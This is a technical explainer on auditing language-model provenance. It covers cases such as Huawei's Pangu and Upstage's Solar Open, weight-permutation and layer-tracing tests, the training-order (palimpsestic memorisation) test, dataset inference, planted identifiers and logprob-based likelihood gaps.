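Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the allegation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder reported that the lab also claimed to have trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

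HonestAGI had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Huawei's lab replied that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code and still train new weights from scratch.

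The correlation of 0.927 is unusual, but there is little data to judge it against, since twelve models make only 66 pairs. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, so a shared training recipe may be enough to produce a figure close to Pangu's. The curves contain less information than the number of layers suggests, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and any two curves that rise smoothly with depth will correlate strongly.

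Later evaluations of the method gave conflicting results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2% of related pairs on the benchmark LeaFBench, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method on a different set of models and found that it also gave high scores to unrelated models.

Yoon and colleagues tested their method on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly built by upcycling a smaller model, and found similar curves for the two models. Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR, which aligns the two models' coordinates, gave stronger evidence of the same derivation, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹.

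The dispute ended without a finding. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis. Zhang and Goldstein's 2026 paper lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool partly in response. It prints the range of scores for unrelated models beside every result, and gives no firm verdict when its estimated probability of descent is between 0.5 and 0.9. They tested it on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs of models, using lineages from the model developers' documentation. Unrelated pairs scored at most 0.66, and related pairs scored at least 0.94.

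### Solar Open and GLM

The South Korean company Upstage developed Solar Open 100B as part of a government project for sovereign AI models, as the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges. In January 2026, critics pointed to a close similarity between its normalisation weights and those of a GLM model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage denied copying and offered training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

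The similarity alone could not support the accusation, because two unrelated sets of normalisation weights would normally have a cosine similarity near 1. Early checkpoints are much better evidence, because a model trained from scratch starts out predicting text no better than chance, whereas an upcycled or fine-tuned one usually predicts it well from the start. An auditor can also run the exact permutation test on the first checkpoint and the finished model. The p-value should be tiny if both come from the same run, since training preserves the order of the hidden units.

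Training logs alone are weaker evidence, because a developer could write them after training. They are more useful if the auditor can measure a checkpoint's error on the training data and the result matches the log.

### Derivatives that the exact test misses

Rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs can defeat the exact test, which looks for matching units in matching positions. Zhu and colleagues rewrote several models in this way and compared them with Llama 2-7B. The table shows some of their results alongside one of the three scores from the HuRef fingerprint.

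| Compared with Llama 2-7B | Related? | Exact test, weights | Exact test, activations | HuRef score | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (the original) | No | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.049 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.00 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 2-7B, rewritten | Yes | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
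| Vicuna 1.5, rewritten | Yes | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.16 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The rewritten Llama 2 gives exactly the same outputs as the original, yet the exact test and HuRef both give results like those for an unrelated model. A high p-value from the exact test is therefore weak evidence that a suspect model is not derived from another if its developer had a reason to hide its origin.

### Comparing two matchings

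For each hidden unit, the robust test in the last column uses a gate value from the unit's row of *G* and an up value from its row of *U*. The feed-forward layer multiplies these two values, so anyone who moves a unit's row in *G* must move its row in *U* to the same position, or the layer will multiply values from different units.

The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the gate and up values of every unit. The auditor then matches the units of the two models twice, first using only their gate values and then using only their up values. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. If one model derives from the other, both matchings should pair each unit with the same counterpart, even if the units have been reordered.

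Suppose a copier reorders the four units of a small layer so that units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the source match units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the suspect. The exact test compares this matching with the original order. The squared displacements are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 10/60 = 0, and the test does not detect the copying. The robust test compares the matching obtained from the gate values with the one obtained from the up values. Both are 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation is 1.

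The test also works for layers of different widths if the auditor pads the smaller one with zeros. For models without gated layers, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues trained a gated layer to imitate each model's original feed-forward layer, then compared the two imitations. The result was about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the earlier, separately trained GPT.

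This more robust test no longer gives a guaranteed p-value. As with the fingerprints that ignore order, shuffling the source's units leaves the result unchanged, so an auditor cannot use shuffled copies to estimate what to expect by chance. Instead, the calculation assumes that the two matchings are unrelated in independent models. If similar training data led both models to develop units with similar gate and up values, both matchings might pair those units, and the result would be too low.

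Zhu and colleagues checked the assumption on the 141 independent pairs among their 21 Llama-type models. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent pairs, and so were the 4,512 p-values for individual layers (32 per pair). This supports ordinary thresholds such as 0.05 or 0.01, but a sample of this size cannot confirm that a reported p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is a true probability. Still, all 69 related pairs gave p-values of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, far below those of the independent pairs.

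The robust test gave less reassuring results for two OLMo models that were initialised separately but trained on the same data. Its p-value was 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. This decline may be chance, since four random numbers fall in decreasing order once in 24 times. It could also have occurred because the shared data gradually made the models' units alike. Repeating the comparison on fully trained models would help show which explanation is right.

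### Retraining single layers

Zhu and colleagues imitated a more determined copier by replacing feed-forward layers of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time. Each new layer was twice as wide as the old one and started from random weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, without changing the rest of the model, and then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2-7B.

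The result was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for 31 of the 32 layers. For the remaining one, layer 31, it was still about 10⁻²⁶, even though the new layer imitated the old one poorly, with an error about 200 times that of the next worst. Retraining individual layers is apparently not enough to evade the test, but the experiment did not cover retraining many layers at once.

This robustness also makes a positive result harder to interpret. The new layers started from their own random weights, so the test was detecting units that had come to do the same job even though their weights were not copied. Ordinary distillation is a much looser form of imitation, because the student trains only on the teacher's final outputs and does not reproduce the output of every layer. Still, a positive robust test on one layer does not strictly prove that the layer's weights came from the source.

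### Tracing individual layers

An auditor can run the robust test on every pair of layers to find which parts of one model match which parts of another. Zhu and colleagues did this for several models pruned from larger ones.

| Derivative | Source | Layers traced | Matching layers in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31 and 32 |
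| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15 and 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama 2-7B | 32 of 32 | All |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2-7B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, then a selection up to 32 |

For the two Llama 3.2 models, a p-value below 0.0001 counted as a match. Llama 3.2-3B and its source have 896 possible pairs of layers, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. Matching the units also showed how Meta had narrowed the layers. In the first layer, the smaller model's 8,192 units corresponded to units scattered across the larger model's 14,336.

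Zhang and Goldstein used MDIR to trace all 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B to its source, a relationship that Spanner missed. They compared a matrix from the attention layers instead of the feed-forward layers. They agreed with Zhu and colleagues on the 13 layers that both traced, and matched the other three to layers 24, 27 and 30 of the source. Two methods that examine different parts of the model are unlikely to agree so closely by accident.

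Layer tracing can also correct a false negative caused by a change in the number of layers. Upstage built an earlier model, the 48-layer SOLAR-10.7B, from the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match because it does not compare models with different numbers of layers. MDIR showed that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report describes.

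Zhu and colleagues used the exact test's statistic to compare StripedHyena-Nous-7B with Mistral-7B, matrix by matrix. The statistic was about 10⁻¹⁶ for the embeddings and about 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the first block's value matrix, but 0.52 for the gate matrix. They concluded that the two models probably shared their embeddings and some attention matrices. They did not combine the results into one p-value, because different matrices in the same block are not independent evidence.

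### What a positive result leaves open

Neither the exact nor the robust test shows which of two models came first, though the models' structure can sometimes help. For example, SOLAR contains layers 9 to 24 of Mistral twice, which would make very little sense if Mistral were derived from SOLAR. Two fine-tunes of equal size give no such clue. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent within families of open models as a separate problem.

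MDIR, like the exact test, does not settle questions of common ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein write that it cannot show which of two related models a third is closer to, or what their last common ancestor looked like. Documentation may be incomplete even for well-known models. For example, Zhang and Goldstein could not tell from the technical report whether Alibaba had made Qwen2.5-7B by training Qwen2-7B further.

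Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can sometimes identify the parents of a merged model, but its answer depends on the list of candidates. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool looks for the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the suspect model. For Monarch-7B, it estimated mixing weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for the three parents, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch, it gave the real parent a mixing weight of 1.000 when that parent was on the list. When the list had only more distant ancestors, it gave one of them 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than how the model was made.

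Comparing weights can't show whether one model was derived from another with permission. Meta made Llama 3.2 by pruning its own model, and the comparison would give the same result if another developer had done this without a licence. Where the licence allows derivatives, any dispute may be about credit, or about a public claim to have trained the model from scratch. The result also applies only to the weights the auditor received, which may not be the ones the developer's service uses.

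## What can be shown when the interface gives the probability of any text?

An auditor who queries a running service at least tests the model that customers use. Of the two random choices in the source's training run, queries can detect traces of the order of the data but not the order of the hidden units. If the interface returns the probability of any text submitted, an auditor who has the source's training transcript can use the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which checks whether the suspect assigns higher probability to passages that came late in the source's training.

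### How the order leaves a trace

Each training step makes the text in the current batch more probable, but later steps fit the weights to other text and undo part of that gain. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this palimpsestic memorisation, after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the old writing still shows faintly under the new.

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jing Huang, another of the test's developers, added one passage to the training data of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. She measured the model's loss on the passage, which is the average negative logprob per token and is lower for more probable text. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then slowly rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. After 200 steps it was still well below the loss in a comparison run without the passage, which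 stayed near 2.74.

The same fading shows up across a whole training run. Potts describes how researchers took a checkpoint saved at step 80,000 and measured its loss on examples from five points in the run. The loss was lowest for examples from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest for examples from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen. A model trained on a different sequence of examples did not show this ordering.

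Researchers did not always expect this. The original Pythia paper, from 2023, looked for passages that the models could reproduce word for word and found them spread evenly over the training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count this as a first null result that later studies overturned with refined methods. Potts suggests that the criterion was too strict to detect the effect, because a passage can become slightly more probable without the model ever reproducing it.

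Other work supports the explanation. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) examined 578 curves showing how a model's loss on its training batches varies with when it saw them, and found consistently strong order effects. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on six datasets in turn kept a record of their order in its internal activations, and that further training on mixed data did not erase a similar record.

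The trend may not be smooth, however. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. Because the test checks for an overall rise from early to late examples, such a peak could make it less sensitive, but could not cause false positives.

### From probabilities to a p-value

The basic test has four steps.

1. Draw *n* passages at random from the transcript and note the position at which the source saw each one.
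2. Submit each passage to the suspect and record its logprob, averaged over the tokens.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation *r* between the logprobs and the positions. As in the weights test, this compares ranks, so only the order of the logprobs matters.
4. Convert *r* to a p-value as in the weights test, using *t* = *r*√((*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)).

The p-value is valid whatever the data contain, because the developer shuffled the passages without regard to their content. As in the weights test, the formula means the auditor does not need to compare the real order with many fresh shuffles.

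When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested unmodified models against their own training order, the correlation *r* between a passage's probability and its place in that order was typically only 0.001 to 0.1. At *r* = 0.01, an auditor who guessed that the more probable of two random passages came later would be right about 50.3% of the time. The test works because it combines this weak evidence from a very large number of passages.

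| Correlation | 10,000 passages | 100,000 passages | 1,000,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | *t* = 0.1, *p* = 0.46 | *t* = 0.3, *p* = 0.38 | *t* = 1.0, *p* = 0.16 |
| 0.01 | *t* = 1.0, *p* = 0.16 | *t* = 3.2, *p* = 0.0008 | *t* = 10, *p* ≈ 10⁻²³ |
| 0.1 | *t* = 10, *p* ≈ 10⁻²³ | *t* = 32, *p* ≈ 10⁻²²⁰ | *t* = 101, *p* ≈ 10⁻²¹⁸⁵ |

Ten times as many passages make *t* about 3.2 times as large, so detecting a correlation one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many passages.

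### Subtracting a reference model

Most of the variation in logprobs is unrelated to training order. Any model can predict a software licence more easily than a page of chess notation, regardless of when the source saw them. The auditor can remove much of this variation with a reference model known to be independent of the source. The test then correlates each text's position in the training order with log *μ*(*x*) − log *μ*₀(*x*), the suspect's logprob for the text minus the reference model's.

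A made-up example with four passages shows the effect.

| Position in training | Suspect's logprob | Reference's logprob | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.99 | −2.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3.97 | −4.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −2.95 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −3.43 | −3.50 | 0.07 |

The suspect's own logprobs have a correlation of −0.4 with training position because the first passage happens to be the easiest. The differences rise steadily with training position, so their correlation with it is 1.

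Kuditipudi and colleagues found that using a reference model cut the number of queries needed for a given p-value by about a factor of ten. The choice of reference makes a large difference. They tested Pythia-6.9b-deduped, which the research group EleutherAI trained on its text collection, the Pile, with duplicate documents removed. The best reference was the model of the same size trained on the full Pile, which contains nearly the same text in a different order.

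| Reference model | *p* with 4 million tokens | *p* with 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.013 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia-160m | 0.90 | 0.0012 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.0079 |

These p-values can be compared with one another but not with the main results below, where the same model gave far smaller p-values from fewer tokens. At 20 million tokens, even the 160-million-parameter Pythia was a better reference than Llama 3 8B, a far more capable model trained on other data. If the corpus is private, only the developer can train a reference model on it, but this result suggests that even a fairly small one would help.

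If the reference model is independent of the source's training order, a poor one only weakens the test. But Company A could produce a false accusation by training a reference on its data in reverse order. That model would assign higher probabilities to the early passages, which came last in its training, so subtracting its logprobs would make any suspect appear to favour the late ones. The auditor should therefore choose the reference, or use a public model that A did not help make.

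### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Developers had made them by ordinary fine-tuning, by training on people's preferences between answers, or by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each Pythia derivative and one million for OLMo, or five million for OLMo-1.7.

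The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for 34 of the 41. Kuditipudi and colleagues report six exceptions, but their detailed results contain seven. The table shows five of the models derived from Pythia models trained on the full Pile. The last column compares each model with the training order of the deduplicated Pile, which its parent did not follow.

| Derivative | *p*, parent's order | *p*, other order |
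|---|---|---|
| eleuther-pythia12b-hh-dpo | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 0.90 |
| open-instruct-pythia-6.9b-tulu | 4.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.25 |
| pythia-1.4b-helpful-sft | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.056 |
| pythia-1.4b-tulu-v2-mix | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| fin-pythia-1.4b | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Larger models retain more of the training order. With 100,000 passages, the p-values for the unmodified Pythia models imply correlations of about 0.03 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.09 at 12 billion. The four Pythia derivatives with p-values above 10⁻⁸ all have 1.4 billion parameters. Size does not fully explain these failures, because two derivatives with 1 billion parameters gave p-values of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁵.

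Three of the four, including the last two in the table, had also become much worse at predicting the original training text. Their loss on it was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their parents, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token had dropped from about 5% to around 1% or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a copier can escape detection this way only by badly damaging the model. This conclusion is convincing for a general-purpose assistant, but a company that wants a model for one narrow task may not care how well it predicts ordinary web text.

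The p-values for the three OLMo exceptions were much less extreme, between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Kuditipudi and colleagues expect more queries to lower them further. Two of the three come from a version of OLMo-1.7 for which the data order of the second training pass was unavailable, so the test had to rely on fainter traces from the first pass.

The comparisons with the wrong order check for false positives. Of the 29 Pythia derivatives, one gave a p-value below 0.05 when tested against the order its parent did not follow, and chance would produce one or two. Six models trained on neither order gave p-values that were all above 0.1. One of the six was a Pythia model trained with a different random seed, which shows that training on the same text is not enough to produce a positive result.

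### Further training and repeated data

Continued training weakens the trace slowly. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated the step-70,000 checkpoint of Pythia-6.9b-deduped as the source and the step-140,000 checkpoint from the same run as its derivative. The derivative had trained on as much new data as the source had in total, but a test on 40,000 passages still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶.

Developers often train on the same data in more than one pass (epoch). The models trained on the deduplicated Pile had about 1.5 epochs, according to EleutherAI's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Since the developers reshuffled the data before the second epoch, the auditor can test each epoch's random order separately. An auditor who tests the first epoch, the second and the whole transcript has three chances of getting a low p-value, and can correct for this by multiplying the lowest one by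 three.

Either epoch's order can give the stronger result. For OLMo-7B, the second epoch's order gave the lower p-values. For Pythia-6.9b-deduped, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁷³ with the first epoch's order and 10⁻³⁸ with the second's. This may be because the second pass covered only about half of the data, so its examples were seen over a shorter stretch of training.

The test could also detect the order of the data in the first epoch after a long second pass. The original OLMo-7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch, and the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million tokens of queries. OLMo-1.7 trained on another 2,300 billion tokens, and the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to give a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

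Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained a very small model, with about 3 million parameters, for ten epochs on 50,000 simple stories. After training, they could generally still detect the order in which the model had seen the stories in each of the last four or five epochs.

### A mislabelled model

The test can also show which of two datasets a model trained on, if the developer shuffled them separately. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on the deduplicated Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.91 with that dataset's order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ with the full Pile's order. The results for an earlier release of the model, v0, matched its label, with p-values of about 10⁻⁷⁸ for the deduplicated order and 0.73 for the full one. Researchers often use the Pythia models to study how training data shapes a model, so a wrong label could spoil any comparison between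 the full and deduplicated versions.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an independent check by a different method. It started from the published initial weights of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, trained copies on the full Pile and on the deduplicated Pile, and measured how far each ended up from EleutherAI's own checkpoints. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the full Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. Changing only the hardware set-up moved the distances by more than that gap, but the copy trained on the full Pile was closer every time. As a control, the author repeated the experiment with the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, whose label nobody doubted, and the copy trained on the deduplicated Pile was closer, as expected.

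The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence". Together with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ from a test that does not involve retraining, it leaves little doubt.

The retraining project also found that many of the published files for the full-Pile version, Pythia-2.8b, were corrupt. Some were exact copies of the "deduped" model's checkpoints, and others were nearly identical to its final weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues may therefore have tested nearly the same weights twice, which could explain why they got almost the same p-value for the two models with the full Pile's order.

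### What the auditor needs

The test requires the order of the training data, or of a part the developer will disclose, and that order must have been random. If a developer saved its cleanest text for the end of training, the test could wrongly identify an unrelated suspect as derived. Clean text is easier for every competent model to predict, so the unrelated suspect would also give higher probability to the late examples. Many developers train in phases with different data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend testing within a single phase, where the order is still random.

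Repeated passages can cause a similar error. When a passage occurs several times in the transcript, Kuditipudi and colleagues use its last position. Frequent passages therefore tend to get late positions, and they also tend to be boilerplate that any model predicts easily. The study's controls show no sign of this error, and a reference model trained on similar text would cancel most of it. An auditor could avoid it entirely by picking one occurrence at random.

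A dishonest accuser could invent the transcript. Company A could query Startup B's model, sort its own training passages by the probabilities it got back, and present the result as its training order. The transcript is good evidence only if A can show that it existed before the dispute. Similarly, an auditor comparing weights needs a copy of the source model that A has not had a chance to rearrange.

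Publishing the training order makes a low p-value harder to interpret. EleutherAI offers the Pile for download already shuffled, so that others can reproduce Pythia's training exactly. A new model trained from scratch on those files, in that order, would get a tiny p-value without any weights having been copied. When the transcript is public, the auditor therefore has to rule out that the suspect model's developer followed it, which is easy if the model appeared before the transcript did.

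The number of queries needed depends on the model, but Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. Someone with the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model could compute that many token probabilities in about 75 minutes on one A100 processor. An outsider has to pay for each query. At the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, $0.40 per million input tokens, 64 million tokens would cost about $26 through an interface that scored whole passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the cost at about $179 for an interface that gives a probability only for the next token, because the auditor has to send each passage repeatedly, one token longer each time.

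An auditor who can test only a limited number of tokens can start with the openings of training examples. These carried the strongest signal in OLMo-7B, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. For the same total number of tokens, there was no significant difference between sending many short passages and sending fewer long ones.

Potts argues that hiding a model's origin from the test takes so much extra training that copying the model becomes pointless. He also says that recent methods for editing memorised text out of a model's weights might hide it with less effort. If such edits could even out the difference between early and late training examples without hurting the model, the test would lose its power.

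### Dataset inference

Earlier methods test whether a model was trained on particular texts, regardless of when. Membership inference tries to decide this for a single example, usually from its logprob, but it works badly on large language models. In a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, such attacks on the Pythia models barely beat random guessing. Those models were trained on most of their data only once or twice, and a passage from outside the training set often closely resembles one inside it. The training-order test can still produce tiny p-values because a guess that is right 50.3% of the time, though useless for one example, is decisive over a million.

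Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, applies the same principle to whole sets. The developer sets aside a random sample of the data and never trains on it. The auditor then compares the suspect model's performance on the training data and on the held-out sample. A model that has learned from the training data should do better on it. For an independent model the two sets are interchangeable, so any difference is due to chance and the auditor can compute a p-value.

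The result is reliable only to the extent that the two sets match. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the problem with using newer documents as the comparison set instead. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could then separate the two sets well without querying the model, presumably from differences in the texts themselves, such as topics and vocabulary. A model's loss can differ between the sets for the same reason. The training-order test avoids this problem because its early and late passages come from one shuffled collection.

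Kuditipudi and colleagues object mainly that the held-out sample has to stay private. Once Startup B has it, B can train on it too, and the difference disappears. That makes it hard for Company A to prove its case in public, because others cannot repeat the test without the sample. A much larger sample would be harder to neutralise, but A would have to leave all of it out of training. Most existing models cannot be tested this way unless the developer happened to set aside a suitable sample. A record of the training order is more likely to exist, since developers can keep one without changing the training run.

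The two tests also support different accusations. If A published its training data but kept the held-out sample private, B could train a new model from scratch on the published data. Dataset inference would flag B's model, correctly showing that it had learned from A's data, but the training-order test would not, as long as B shuffled the data independently.

### Planted identifiers

A developer can also mark a model deliberately by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. In one method, the model memorises a random string of binary digits. An independent model would produce a given string of 40 digits by chance about once in a trillion attempts, so one correct answer is strong evidence. This test takes far fewer queries than the training-order test, and the auditor needs no probabilities.

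The developer has to plant the identifier before releasing the model, so the method can't be used on models already released. Planting it also changes the model without benefiting its users. The identifier then has to survive any changes the copier makes. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning often destroys a related kind of mark, a watermark that a model has learned to leave in the text it writes. Once the developer reveals a secret prompt to prove a claim, the next copier can block the prompt or train the response away, so each identifier may support only one public accusation.

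## What if the interface returns only a few probabilities?

The training-order test needs an interface that scores any text the auditor submits, which commercial services seldom offer. Some do return the probability of each token the model writes. An auditor who has the source's weights can use those probabilities to screen for derivatives, but not to prove descent. With several thousand probabilities for a single position in a text, the auditor can also determine whether the suspect has the source's output layer, the last matrix in the network.

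### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, describes an optional setting that adds logprobs to the model's replies. For each token the model wrote, the customer gets its logprob and a list of the most likely alternatives with their logprobs. The page lists no logprobs field for the customer's own text. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a customer posted a working request for 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano.

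If an interface returns the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, an auditor who wants the probability of "Paris" after some prompt can read it from the list when "Paris" is there. Otherwise, the auditor learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token. Rare words are the most likely to be missing, so these lists are a poor substitute for scoring a whole passage.

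Models that reason before they answer are harder to audit. According to another forum report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned logprobs when the customer set the reasoning effort to "none", but returned an empty list if the customer also required replies in a fixed data format. OpenAI lists "none" as available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If logprobs still depend on that setting, an auditor can get them from only some of the GPT-6 models. Even if a model returned logprobs after reasoning, the probabilities of its answer would depend on that reasoning. OpenAI provides the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, according to its reference page, so an auditor could not run another model on the same text.

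*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave any access to logprobs at the time, and only for a handful of models. Companies that host other developers' open models can also offer logprobs, and a startup that adapts an open model may well rent computing from one of these companies.

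### Comparing two likelihoods

In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee examined what an auditor can learn from ordinary replies, without controlling the prompts or planting an identifier. They tested 182 model variants from six families using a measure called the "sequence-likelihood gap", which requires no training. The measure separated a model's descendants from other members of the same family with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00. This is harder than separating descendants from unrelated models, because models in one family often share training data and design.

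The simplest gap of this kind compares the probabilities that two models give to the same reply. The service returns the suspect's logprob for each token, log *q*(*y*ᵢ). The auditor runs the source model on the same prompt and reply, reads off log *p*(*y*ᵢ), and averages the differences over the *n* tokens:

gap = (1/*n*) Σ [log *q*(*y*ᵢ) − log *p*(*y*ᵢ)]

If the suspect is an exact copy of the source, every term is zero. If the models differ, the average tends to be positive, because the suspect mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability. For text sampled at temperature 1, the average approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

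Suppose that only three tokens are possible. The table compares a suspect with its parent and with an unrelated model, using natural logarithms.

| Token | Suspect's probability | Parent's probability | Difference in logprob | Unrelated model's probability | Difference in logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −1.61 |
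| Average over the suspect's text | | | 0.04 | | 0.50 |

The auditor needs only the logprob of each token the suspect generates, because sampling produces tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The suspect generates A six times in ten and C once in ten, so a plain average over its text gives each difference the right weight. This average is noisy, since the difference at a single token can range from −0.69 to 0.18 even for the parent. If the tokens were independent, about 660 of them would reduce the standard error of the parent's gap to 0.01.

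Without the suspect's logprobs, the auditor has only the source's logprobs for the text, which depend on how predictable the writing is as well as how closely the models are related. Kim and Lee report that their signal "collapses entirely" in this case, although methods that compare the texts themselves still work if the auditor knows the prompts.

Comparing probabilities can also work if the auditor knows the prompts. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores each of the suspect's replies under the source and three independent reference models. As in the training-order test, the reference models help to correct for how predictable the text is. A small neural network, trained on replies from the source and the reference models, turns the four sets of logprobs into a similarity score. On three reasoning models, at a threshold that wrongly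 flagged 3% of independent models, this method detected 89–93% of derivatives, compared with 63–72% using the source's likelihood alone.

That simpler score still had an AUROC between 0.899 and 0.965. Kim and Lee's task was harder, because the comparison models came from the source's own family and the auditor had no control over the prompts, which may explain the difference in results. Even with the reference models, the method of Yang and colleagues detected only 54% of derivatives of Llama 3.1-8B at the same false-positive rate.

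### Screening for derivatives

Kim and Lee found that an auditor cannot use a likelihood gap to identify which derivative a service is running. A gap of 0.04 indicates how far a suspect model has moved from the source, but two fine-tunes for different purposes could have moved equally far.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Kim and Lee, 2026) attempts to reconstruct family trees of models, but its method requires full scoring access and could not do this from only a few probabilities. The auditor also needs a set of probe texts for each task on which developers may have fine-tuned the models, and the method does not yet cover unknown tasks.

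A system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, can defeat the screening. If Startup B tells its copy of Company A's model to write in an archaic style, the copy will give high probabilities to words that have low probabilities in A's model without that instruction. The gap would then be large even though the weights are identical.

Many accusations would also be wrong at the lower end of Kim and Lee's range, an AUROC of 0.85. If the scores of derivatives and of other models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the other models would catch about 43% of the derivatives. Among 100 services, 10 of which run derivatives, it would flag about four of the derivatives and four or five of the others. Like most similarity scores, the gap also has no exact p-value.

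Kim and Lee nevertheless propose that services return one logprob per token as a transparency standard. This was the least demanding disclosure they tested that made screening possible, and they recommend using the results for triage, not enforcement. The proposal seems reasonable, because a service already computes the probability to sample the token, and returning it discloses neither the weights nor the training data. The benefit is mostly limited to source models with public weights, since otherwise only the source's developer can compute the source's logprobs, which are needed to calculate the gap.

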